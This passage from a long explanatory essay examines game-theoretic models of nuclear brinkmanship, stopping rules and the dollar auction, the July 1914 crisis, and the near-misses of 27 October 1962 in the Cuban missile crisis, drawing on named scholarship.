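| 10% | 4.3 months | 0.9% |
| 50% | 11.7 months | 2.3% |
| 90% | 4.3 months | 0.9% |
| 95% | 2.3 months | 0.5% |

The risk has two opposite effects on how many troops a defender needs. It makes war less attractive to the challenger, so a smaller army may be enough to deter an attack. But it also makes war less attractive to the defender, who may need a larger army to make a promise to fight back believable. Schram thinks this helps explain why President Dwight Eisenhower's administration struggled to replace conventional forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

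In the model, governments also have a reason to act quickly and with a lot of force. Schram applies this to the Soviet Union's suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and to India's actions in Kashmir in 2019, neither of which fits the restraint Powell's 2015 model predicts. Both cases are consistent with Schram's theory, but they do not show that fear of a long war was the motive. His result also depends on time being the main source of danger. If a sudden, heavy attack is likely to provoke a nuclear response, a quick war could be more dangerous than a long one, and Schram leaves this to future research.

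### When resolve makes a government more careful

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, show that whether a more determined leader takes a bigger risk depends on what the leader has to do to create the risk. They compare two kinds of contest. In a contest of nerves, each side just raises the danger, and doing so costs a determined leader no more than a hesitant one. In a contest of capabilities, a side raises the danger by doing something useful and expensive, such as running a blockade or arming a friendly force, and the expense may depend on how determined that side is.

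In their examples, a challenger has moved against a prize worth 1, and the defender can respond cautiously or boldly. The cautious response carries a 5 per cent risk of war and saves 40 per cent of the prize if war is avoided. The bold response carries a 20 per cent risk and saves 75 per cent. In the contest of nerves, war is worth −2 to a less resolved defender and −1 to a more resolved one. In the contest of capabilities, war is worth −0.3 and −0.1, but responding also reduces the defender's payoff. The reduction for the less resolved defender is 0.45 for the cautious response and 0.5 for the bold one, and for the more resolved defender it is 0.1 and 0.4.

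| Contest | Defender | Result of caution | Result of boldness | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves | Less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 | Caution |
| Nerves | More resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 | Boldness |
| Capabilities | Less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 | Boldness |
| Capabilities | More resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 | Caution |

The order reverses in the contest of capabilities because the more resolved defender has a cautious response that is fairly effective and requires little sacrifice. Caution requires almost as much sacrifice as boldness from the less resolved defender, so it chooses boldness for the better result. In general, greater resolve leads to less risk if it increases the extra sacrifice required by the bolder response enough to outweigh the greater tolerance of war. Moving from caution to boldness requires an extra sacrifice of 0.3 from the more resolved defender and only 0.05 from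 the less resolved one, a gap of 0.25. The bold response adds 15 percentage points of risk, and war is 0.2 less bad for the more resolved defender, so its greater tolerance of war is worth only 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03.

Kenkel and Schram proved that in every contest of nerves in which nobody starts a war on purpose, a more resolved defender runs at least as much risk as a less resolved one and gets at least as good a settlement. Their result holds for any order of offers, bluffs and replies. It is consistent with Powell's finding that the more resolved side can lose, because they compare a defender with a more resolved version of itself, while he also compared two opponents. They also use "resolve" more narrowly, to mean only how well a government would do in a full-scale war.

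Whether a real crisis is more like a contest of nerve or of military strength is an empirical question. North Korea may be willing to run nuclear risks but have little ability to fight an effective conventional war. Western weapons, by contrast, helped Ukraine to keep fighting and brought a risk of a wider war, but governments did not send them in the hope that Russia would lose its nerve first.

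### Which crises the models describe

Some political scientists sort nuclear crises by whether either side would gain much from using nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control how far the crisis escalates. A government may gain from using them first if it fears losing a small arsenal to an attack, or if its strategy relies on early nuclear use. Leaders have more control when nobody else can launch a weapon, each side knows the other's red lines, conventional attacks are unlikely to hit nuclear forces, and the two governments can talk to each other.

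| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from nuclear first use | "Stability-instability": India and China at Doklam, 2017 | "Brinkmanship": Cuba, 1962 |
| Much to gain from nuclear first use | "Staircase": India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | "Firestorm": a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

Powell's auction and the contest of nerves fit the Cuban missile crisis, where neither side wanted to strike first but events could have escaped the control of both. At Doklam, a border area in the Himalayas, there was little risk of events getting out of control that either side could use to put pressure on the other, so conventional strength mattered more. Snyder's argument works best in this setting. Schram's model requires a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident, and he assumes that nobody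 would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear attack.

A model of accidents is less useful for a staircase crisis, because nuclear war would come from a decision. But an advantage from striking first does not have to lead to war. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell described a large class of games between two superpowers in which the chance of a general nuclear war is zero even though striking first gives a significant advantage. With more than two superpowers, the crisis stays completely stable if each government would strike first only when it was sufficiently sure that war was coming, which means more than two-thirds sure with three superpowers and more than three-quarters sure with four.

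A firestorm crisis combines both dangers, and none of these models covers it well. Real cases can also be hard to classify. The table lists Kargil as a crisis that leaders could control, but Schram cites it as a case that Powell's 2015 model can explain, and in that model leaders hold back because they fear losing control.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that governments weigh risks calmly and choose whatever gives the best result on average, an assumption Pauly and McDermott dispute. They also assume that the two sides share a good deal of knowledge. In Powell's auction, neither side knows the other's resolve, but both know how likely each level of resolve is and what each believes about the other's. Schram assumes that both governments know everything relevant about each other. Only the defender in his model can build up its army, and he acknowledges that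 some of his results could change if the challenger could arm too.

Powell keeps the stakes fixed for the whole crisis because the mathematics would otherwise become much harder. In practice, giving way may hurt a leader more after a week of public threats than on the first day. His resolve would then rise as the crisis went on, and he might ignore a limit he had set himself at the start.

The size of the risk depends most on whether both sides know how fast the danger is growing, as the model assumes. In 1986 the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that, in a model of this kind, a crisis that becomes dangerous more quickly is no more likely to end in disaster, because both sides quit sooner. Powell relies on this result when he treats governments as bidding directly in risk. But governments can only quit sooner if they notice that the danger is growing faster. Suppose that two leaders believe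 the chance of nuclear war is 0.15 per cent a day, and that each is prepared to hold on for ten days, accepting a total risk of about 1.5 per cent. If the true figure is 0.6 per cent a day, they will have run a risk of nearly 6 per cent by the time either of them quits.

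## Can a leader decide in advance where to stop?

A leader who fears going too far in a crisis can adopt a stopping rule, a limit set before the crisis starts on how far his side will escalate before it halts or gives way. Some stopping rules rule out particular acts, such as firing on the other side's ships. Others set a level of danger that the leader will not accept, which is easy to get wrong even though it sounds more precise.

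Suppose a leader decides never to take a step that carries more than an 8 per cent chance of nuclear war. He then takes four steps, with risks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per cent, all within his limit. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section's worked examples.) His chance of getting through all four is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 85.7 per cent, so he has accepted a 14.3 per cent chance of nuclear war. Smaller steps are no safer if there are enough of them, since ten steps at 2 per cent each carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent.

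The leader could instead limit the total risk. With a limit of 8 per cent, he would stop after the third step, when the total is 6.9 per cent. But by then he has survived those three steps, and their risk can no longer hurt him. He has to choose between giving way and taking a fourth step, which carries an 8 per cent risk regardless of the steps before it. It is reasonable to ignore the earlier risk at that point, but if he was always going to do so, he never really had a limit on the total.

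A leader may also lose more by giving way as the crisis goes on, especially once his allies have committed themselves. In the table, winning is worth 10 and a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples, but the loss from giving way grows from 10 to 150. The last column shows how likely he must think the other side is to give way for the next step to look worthwhile.

| Step | Risk of this step | Total risk so far | Loss from giving way instead | Chance of winning needed |
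|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.0% | 30 | 49% |
| 3 | 4% | 6.9% | 70 | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 14.3% | 150 | 46% |

The danger of each step grows eightfold from the first to the last, yet the leader needs no more optimism at the end than at the beginning. The calculation assumes that he makes the mistake of looking only one step ahead and expecting to be able to back down afterwards with the same loss. If he had considered the whole series at the start, he would have rejected it, because a 14.3 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 143, and he could have given way for a loss of 10.

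### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik turned this kind of trap into a party game, which he published in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay what he bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives the example of a player who has bid 20 cents against a rival's 25. He can quit and lose 20 cents, or bid 30 and hope to gain 70. The rival then faces the same choice. When the bids reach 95 cents and a dollar, the trailing player would still rather bid $1.05 and hope to lose only 5 cents than quit and lose 95. Shubik wrote that "a total of payments between three and five dollars is not uncommon", and recommended playing when spirits were high and people had not yet begun to calculate.

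In Powell's auction the bids are risks, so a government that survives has lost nothing by bidding, whereas Shubik's bidders lose money with every raise. A crisis usually involves both kinds of bid, since governments also lose money, reputation and sometimes lives.

People who do calculate can avoid the trap, according to O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*. If both players have $2.50 and bids rise in nickels (5 cents), the first should open at 60 cents and the other should stay silent. The reason becomes clear if we start from the largest possible bid:

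- Nobody can top a bid of $2.50, so whoever makes it wins.
- A player who has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 by adding 95 cents, which is worth doing for a dollar. His rival has bid at most $1.50 and would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50 first, which gains him nothing. So a bid of $1.55 is already enough to win.
- By the same reasoning, a player who has bid 60 cents can jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents. A rival who has bid nothing would have to pay $1.55 to get there first, so he does better to stay out.

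Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, give the general formula. If *b* is each player's budget and *s* is the prize, both counted in nickels, the opening bid is

(*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1) + 1

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here *b* is 50 and *s* is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 nickels, or 60 cents.

The best opening bid depends heavily on the budget. If each player has $2.85, the formula gives an opening bid of 95 cents. If each has $2.90, it gives 5 cents. A player who is wrong about his rival's budget by five cents may open with a bid that leads the rival to bid against him. In a crisis, the rival's budget corresponds roughly to the other side's resolve, which governments know much less accurately than that.

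O'Neill's solution also depends on a rival who makes no mistakes and cares only about his own money. Waniek and colleagues worked out what a malicious rival, who wants only to make the other player lose money, would do to someone who follows it. The first player opens at 60 cents and the malicious player bids 65 cents. The first player then jumps to $1.55, which should end the auction, but the malicious player bids $2.50. He wins the dollar at a loss of $1.50, while the player who followed O'Neill's strategy loses $1.55.

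O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction traps bidders only if they are in some way irrational. Later theorists disagreed. As Waniek and colleagues summarise the debate, Leininger showed in 1989 that escalation can occur in equilibrium if the players choose their moves partly at random. Demange showed in 1992 that if the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

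Escalation can happen without budgets too. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) describes an equilibrium in which the trailing bidder raises with a probability of 1 minus twice the smallest raise divided by the prize. With five-cent raises and a one-dollar prize, that is 90 per cent. Taking the lead costs him 10 cents more than he has already bid and gives him a 10 per cent chance of winning the dollar at once, so on average he neither gains nor loses by raising. The auctioneer collects no more than a dollar on average, but about one such contest in eight goes on for another twenty raises or more, and by then each player has bid over a dollar.

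Planning to quit at once is not always sensible either. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) proves that if neither bidder in the dollar auction has a budget limit, it is not an equilibrium for both to plan never to bid. If one is certain to drop out, the other can take the dollar with a small bid. Likewise, if each side in a crisis expects the other to be sensible and back down, each has a reason to escalate.

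### Why limits give way

Ødegaard and Zheng point out that a bidder may choose his highest price in advance but change his mind when the bidding reaches it, because he cannot recover the money he has already bid and one more small raise would put him in front. A textbook chapter, *Escalation* (2008), adds the wish to keep earlier investments from going to waste, and gives the American troop build-up in Vietnam in the 1960s as an example. A leader can therefore have a reason to take another step whether he disregards the risk he has already run or wants to justify the lives already lost and the money already spent.

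A stopping rule also limits only one side's actions. If two leaders each allow themselves four steps with the risks given earlier, and both take all four, each side's steps carry a risk of about 14 per cent, but the total risk is nearly 27 per cent.

The leader cannot measure the risk either, and nothing that happens in the crisis is likely to correct his estimate. Suppose he stops after three steps, believing he has run a 6.9 per cent risk of war, when each step was twice as dangerous as he thought. His chance of getting through all three without a war was about 87 per cent, rather than the 93 per cent he assumed. Because he would probably have avoided war in either case, he learns almost nothing from having done so about whether his estimates were right.

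A limit on acts avoids this difficulty because people can see whether a ship has fired. But it does not limit the danger, because a navy that never fires can still follow submarines too closely.

The other side may also find out what the limit is. An opponent who knows that a leader will stop at 8 per cent risk only has to be willing to go to 9, and has no reason to settle for less than the leader would concede at that point. In Powell's model, this knowledge would end the crisis at once, so a known limit is safer for everyone but leaves the side that has it with a worse outcome. The leader therefore has a reason to keep his limit secret, but if only he and a few advisers know it, he can go past it without embarrassment.

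In the dollar auction, two players who can talk may agree to stop and split the dollar. One of them can also drop out early and let the other have it, which leaves both better off than a long contest would. Governments can do the same, and they usually lose least by conceding early. But neither course is a stopping rule, because an agreement needs the other side's consent and an early exit gives up the dispute before a limit is really tested.

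### Never yield, always punish

If limits are hard to keep, a leader might do better to set none. If he could convince the other side that he would never yield, and it was still able to back down, it would have to give way and he would not need to run any risk. A driver in a game of chicken uses the same reasoning when he throws out his steering wheel so that the other driver, who can still steer, has to swerve.

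Suppose each government can commit itself irrevocably, without knowing whether the other has already done so. A government that commits alone gains 10, and the other loses 10. If both commit, there is a war and each loses 1,000. If neither does, nothing changes. Let *x* be the chance that the other side has committed. On average, committing is worth 10 × (1 − *x*) − 1,000 × *x*, and not committing is worth −10 × *x*. Committing is better only if *x* is below 1 per cent, so in this example a government should not commit if it has even a small suspicion that its opponent has.

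The other side also has to receive the commitment and believe it. If an interpreter softens it, or an intelligence service dismisses it as a bluff, the target will behave as it would have anyway and the sender will be committed to war. As with an automatic launch system, the sender would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success, and few diplomatic messages are that reliable.

*The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, examines bidders who care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own gain. When two such bidders meet, both spend most of their budgets, even though each knows how the other feels. If each has $2.50, one pays $2.50 and the other pays $1.50 in an auction for one dollar.

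A government that follows the more modest rule "always punish" answers every attack so that no attacker gains, without insisting on winning. The weakness is that it also answers attacks it wrongly thinks have happened. Suppose two governments follow the rule and each has a 1 per cent chance a week of mistaking an accident for an attack. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 65 per cent. The mistaken government then punishes one that did not attack, which the rule obliges to punish in return, and neither has any reason under the rule to stop.

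The exchange may also grow, because people tend to notice harm done to them more than harm they do. If each reply is 10 per cent heavier than the blow it answers, the tenth reply is more than twice as heavy as the first. If each side instead returns four-fifths of what it suffered, the tenth reply is about an eighth as heavy as the first and the exchange dies down. But an aggressor can then gain a little each time, which a government that cares a lot about credibility will find hard to accept.

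### Could a nuclear war stop after one weapon?

A firebreak is a recognised line at which escalation might halt, and the most familiar one lies between conventional and nuclear weapons. The American strategist Herman Kahn treated it as one of several in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder has 44 rungs, from a vague crisis to what he called "spasm" war, in which governments fire everything they have. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated crises, still sorts the models' reasoning using his scheme, including his idea of "escalation dominance", the ability to pressure an opponent by escalating further than it can.

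Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs, which can be reassuring because they give a leader many places to stop between a border skirmish and the end of a civilisation. They can also be alarming, because the next rung is always close and small steps add up.

The best argument that a nuclear war could stay limited is that the first explosion would not remove the reasons for avoiding total war. Suppose a country has just lost an airbase to a single weapon, and its opponent still has hundreds of warheads on submarines. The country's leader cannot undo that loss, and a full attack would still lead the opponent to destroy his cities, so he has reason to stop if he considers only what he can still change. Both leaders would also be very frightened, and might accept a settlement that they had rejected the day before.

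Armies have respected limits even in very violent wars. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, because a rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much and where.

The same example shows why it would be hard to keep a nuclear war limited. "No nuclear weapons" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but a limited nuclear war would already have broken it. The remaining limits, such as using only small weapons, hitting only military targets or fighting only at sea, are harder to recognise. An officer who sees a flash on a sensor cannot immediately tell how large the attacker meant the explosion to be, or whether it is the only one. An airbase may be next to a city. An attacker may regard a strike as limited because it falls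 outside his own country, even when it falls inside his opponent's. If the weapon damages radars or communications, the leader has to decide whether to stop with less information about what is happening.

Each side must also believe that the other will stop. A leader who expects a larger attack may want to fire before he loses his missiles, even if he would gladly have ended the war. Submarines reduce this pressure, but a state that relies on a small land-based arsenal still faces it.

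The balance between these arguments depends largely on the chance that an attack brings a reply, which is unknown. Suppose the first attack uses one weapon and each reply uses twice as many as the attack it answers.

| Chance of a reply each time | Wars that end after the first weapon | Wars that pass 250 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 8% |
| 90% | 10% | 48% |

No past war shows how likely a nuclear war is to stop early, because the only state that has used nuclear weapons in war used them against an enemy that had none. Officials have had to rely on war games, whose players know that nobody will die. A nuclear war might stop early, but it seems quite unreasonable for a leader to start one because he is confident that it would.

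### July 1914

The First World War began partly because Germany tried to keep a war local while risking a general one. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder of the heir to its throne, gave it a 48-hour ultimatum on 23 July 1914 and declared war on it five days later. Germany had promised Austria its support. According to Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was taking a "calculated risk". He hoped that Austria could defeat Serbia and that the crisis would split Russia and France from Britain, and he accepted that it might bring a war with Russia and France.

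On 29 July Bethmann learned that Russia had begun to mobilise against Austria. At three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated settlement, and told them that Germany would not let them drag it into a "world conflagration". He did not want to go any further, whether or not he had set this limit beforehand. But Austria was already at war. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

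Mobilisation was dangerous because the German army planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, warned that the military position was getting worse "from day to day". In the document published as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), he pressed for German mobilisation although he accepted that it would probably bring in France. Generals elsewhere also thought it important to move first. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage, at a time when machine guns and barbed wire were giving it to defenders.

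These facts support a well-known account in which the leaders lost control. Barbara Tuchman wrote in *The Guns of August* (1962) that the rulers tried to back away but that "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". On this view, a stopping rule would have been useless, because the leaders were bound by the armies' timetables before any of them reached the limit.

*New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates how far the leaders of 1914 understood the risks they were taking. Trachtenberg argues that they knew what they were risking. Russia had started military preparations on 24 and 25 July and tried to hide them, which would have been unnecessary if they were harmless. On 30 July the French advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them. The ministers in St Petersburg had already decided to stand by Serbia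 even if it meant war.

Trachtenberg calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a settlement "largely correct", but he objects that there would have been no movement towards a settlement without the military danger. Bethmann had thought the Russians were bluffing until they began to mobilise. Trachtenberg writes that "credibility and risk are two sides to a coin". A step that persuades an opponent to negotiate may also persuade him that war is coming and that he had better fight it now, and Bethmann felt both pressures that night.

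This account of why limits fail is more useful than the one about timetables. The Russians could not have made their warning believable without shortening the time left for an answer. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, did not tell Germany until 29 July that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war. That day he also offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria if it accepted mediation. Even a leader who wanted to stop needed terms the others could accept, and Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government had given to the terms of a settlement.

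Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, the other two contributors to the debate, think this spreads the responsibility too widely. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. He thinks Russia and France mobilised because they correctly believed that Germany was going to attack. If he is right, the war did not result from a loss of control. Bethmann later admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war.

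Some German officers had wanted a war for years and had thought about how an ultimatum could start it. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) quotes an admiral's diary entry on a prewar meeting of the Kaiser's military chiefs. The admiral complained that the chief of the general staff wanted war soon but had not proposed the obvious method, an ultimatum to Russia or France "which would unleash the war with right on our side". The sender of such an ultimatum wants the target to refuse. No limit on escalation will restrain him, because he is escalating deliberately.

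Trachtenberg replies that French and Russian leaders had similar thoughts. The French general Édouard de Castelnau wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic occasion to fight. In a note on 6 August, President Raymond Poincaré said the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept American mediation. Schuker answers that in France and Russia mostly soldiers thought this way, and they had little power. Poincaré was a civilian, but the war had already begun when he wrote his note.

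Germany's decision to back Austria, knowing that it might mean a European war, does not seem like a loss of control, and Russia's preparations do not look like an accident. But Bethmann's telegram is hard to reconcile with a government that simply wanted war. It failed because other governments, and his own generals, were already acting. The leaders chose to take these risks but had much less say in when the risks ended.

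The comparison with a nuclear crisis is limited in an important way, because in 1914 several governments thought they could win, and some of their generals were pleased when war came. Leaders of two states with second-strike capability have no such hope, so they should try harder to stop and start trying sooner. Tuchman's account may have helped John F. Kennedy do so. He read her book the year it came out, and The National Interest's *The Great War* describes her interpretation as mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis that October.

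## How close did mistakes bring the Cuban missile crisis to nuclear use?

In October 1962 John F. Kennedy mostly took steps he could reverse, but the crisis came closest to nuclear use through events that neither he nor Khrushchev had ordered.

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet medium-range nuclear missiles in western Cuba. Khrushchev had sent them in secret. Morgan's (2023) review of the scholarship, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, concludes that Khrushchev's two main motives were to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to narrow the large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. He also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

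Kennedy considered bombing the sites, but the general in charge of tactical aircraft told him that even a large attack would miss 5 to 10 per cent of the missiles. The attack would also have killed many Soviet soldiers. Instead, he announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He intended to order air strikes and an invasion if the blockade failed, and told his commanders to be ready on 29 or 30 October. The US Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of nuclear war. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter the next morning, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

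### Saturday 27 October

The worst incidents happened on that one Saturday. Times below are in Washington time, and most come from the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) and from documents that the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, published alongside his work. The time of the order on the submarine comes from the historian Martin Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*.

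| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.00 a.m. | A U-2 leaves Alaska for the North Pole to collect fallout from Soviet nuclear tests |
| Dawn | Soviet troops move nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba |
| Morning | Khrushchev's second letter reaches Kennedy and his advisers |
| About 11.20 a.m. | A Soviet missile destroys another U-2 over eastern Cuba |
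| Just before noon | The U-2 from Alaska strays into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters take off to intercept it |
| 1.41 p.m. | Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learns that the plane is missing and telephones Kennedy four minutes later |
| 2.25 p.m. | The plane lands in Alaska |
| About 5 p.m. | The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly orders his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo |
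| 7.45 p.m. | The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, meets the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin |

### The plane over Cuba

Khrushchev had forbidden his anti-aircraft crews to fire at U-2s because he expected the Americans to hit back. That morning a crew in eastern Cuba was tracking a U-2 flown by Major Rudolph Anderson. The Soviet officers thought an invasion was imminent and that his photographs would help guide it. When they called headquarters, the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, was out. His deputy, Grechko, gave permission to fire, and the missile killed Anderson. The Soviet defence minister later told Pliyev that the decision had been "too hasty", but no officer was punished.

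Nobody in Washington could explain why the Soviet Union would shoot down a plane just as it was offering a deal. Robert Kennedy was not sure who had fired, and he spoke that evening as if it might have been the Cubans. The president had said beforehand that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States would attack the missile battery responsible, and his military chiefs now urged him to do so. He refused because an attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and he feared it might escalate the conflict. The attack would have been retaliation for a shootdown that Khrushchev had forbidden.

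### The plane over Siberia

Captain Charles Maultsby flew to the North Pole to sample the air, a mission unrelated to Cuba. American planes had been making these flights throughout October, and nobody had thought of stopping them when the crisis began. Near the pole the northern lights dazzled him, so he could not take proper bearings from the stars, and his compass was useless. He turned for home in the wrong direction and crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, more than a thousand miles off course.

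At least six Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot down the U-2, but failed. Two F-102 fighters then took off from Alaska to bring it home and protect it from the Soviet planes. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, ground crews had replaced the F-102s' conventional missiles with nuclear ones earlier that week, when their squadron went on higher alert. The alert was intended to make the United States safer, but because of it, the planes responding to a navigation error carried nuclear weapons.

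American listening posts could follow Maultsby's position by intercepting Soviet radar reports, but his commanders did not tell him because that might have revealed that they could read the traffic. Lieutenant Fred Okimoto, a navigator in Alaska, worked out roughly where he was from the sunrise. Okimoto could see its first glow, but Maultsby said by radio that he could not. Maultsby therefore had to be far to the west, and needed to turn left until the constellation Orion was off his right wingtip. An unfamiliar voice on the radio was telling him to turn right, which would have taken him deeper into the Soviet Union. Maultsby challenged the voice with a code, got no reply and ignored it. He ran out of fuel on the way back and glided the last part.

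McNamara learned of the U-2 flight more than an hour and a half after the plane had entered Soviet airspace. When Kennedy heard that Soviet and American fighters were both in the air, he said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." McNamara cancelled the sampling flights and recalled a second U-2 that had set off on the same route. Khrushchev complained the next day that his side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. No evidence has emerged that anyone in Moscow did, and a nuclear attack would have been unlikely to begin with a single aircraft. The more realistic danger was probably a fight between the two groups of fighters.

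### The submarine

The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with 21 conventional torpedoes and a nuclear one. The American navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 24 October it set out a procedure for getting the submarines to surface and identify themselves. It would drop four or five small explosive charges as a signal, and a submarine should then come up and head east. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but the captains said in later interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

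The signals also sounded worse underwater than intended. On at least one destroyer, sailors wrapped the charges in cardboard so they would explode deeper, next to the submarine. Aboard B-59, the batteries were nearly flat and the temperature in most compartments was between 45 and 50 degrees Celsius. Men were fainting, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* gives one account of what followed, by the leader of the radio-intercept team on board. After about four hours of explosions, a stronger one shook the boat. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was travelling on B-59, he decided to surface.

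Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), American ships and planes surrounded the boat, and Savitsky thought they were attacking. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow ladder down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, could see that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

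Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He described a plane that switched on searchlights and fired past the submarine, blinding the men on the bridge. He said a captain might have dived on instinct, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it, adding, "That is war." He did not mention the order to prepare the torpedo or his own part in the incident.

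Sherwin credits Arkhipov with preventing a launch that he thinks would certainly have brought a nuclear reply. Sergey Radchenko (2025), in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objects that the story rests on contradictory oral history. He agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". Morgan accepts Ketov's version and concludes that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people used to think.

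The sceptics seem right about how far the order got. Orlov does not say that the torpedo was ever ready, and in Ketov's account nobody below heard the order. It is also unclear whether Kennedy would have replied to the loss of a few ships with nuclear weapons, although he would have been under enormous pressure to do so. But in both accounts the captain was out of touch with his superiors and believed that a war might have begun. That belief mattered because, according to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Peace News, which compares the versions, says that Savitsky also needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer. If so, the system worked when Arkhipov refused, though the navy had not put a third senior officer on every boat.

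### The warheads nobody had counted

The Soviet Union had 164 nuclear warheads in Cuba by 27 October. American officials assumed that the medium-range missiles had warheads, although they could not find the warheads themselves. They did not know about 104 others for short-range weapons, which were meant to stop a landing. Eighty of these were for cruise missiles and had yields of up to 20 kilotons, a little more than the Hiroshima bomb.

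Kennedy had accidentally encouraged Khrushchev to send some of the nuclear weapons that were in Cuba. On 4 September he warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons there. Khrushchev heard of this three days later and responded by adding nuclear warheads for short-range rockets. He kept them secret, so they could not deter an invasion, and Kennedy did not know that his troops would face them if he ordered one.

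On 26 October John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of a rocket launcher in Cuba and pointed out that it could fire nuclear as well as conventional warheads. Nobody followed this up. The military chiefs kept recommending an invasion without considering how nuclear weapons would affect it. American officials did not learn that the warheads had been in Cuba until a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana in 1992.

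Morgan thinks an invasion would probably have led to nuclear use. A lieutenant and a couple of technicians could have launched one of the cruise missiles, because the warheads had no security devices. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, moved some of them closer to remote units. He wrote later that his side was outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms and could have repelled a massive assault only with tactical nuclear weapons. The shooting-down of Anderson's plane had already shown that officers expecting an invasion might ignore an order from Moscow.

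Radchenko disputes that Pliyev could have fired the short-range weapons on his own authority. The evidence that he could is a draft order of 8 September that nobody signed or sent. On 22 October the Kremlin seems to have explicitly forbidden any nuclear use, and it repeated the ban several times. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Beloborodov said that using these weapons would have been "the beginning of the end".

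Pliyev probably had no permission to use nuclear weapons, but that is only moderately reassuring. Soviet troops broke the ban on shooting at U-2s before any American soldier had landed, and the ban on nuclear use would have had to survive bombing, broken communications and heavy losses. Kennedy held off the invasion, so the ban was never tested. He did not know the main reason for holding off, which was that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads.

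### The meeting that was "not an ultimatum"

Kennedy's advisers spent much of Saturday debating how to answer Khrushchev's two letters. Most wanted to accept the first and ignore the second's demand about Turkey. Kennedy repeatedly suggested a trade, since the Jupiters were obsolete and Khrushchev could present their removal as a win. The formal reply offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy then sent his brother to Dobrynin with a private message.

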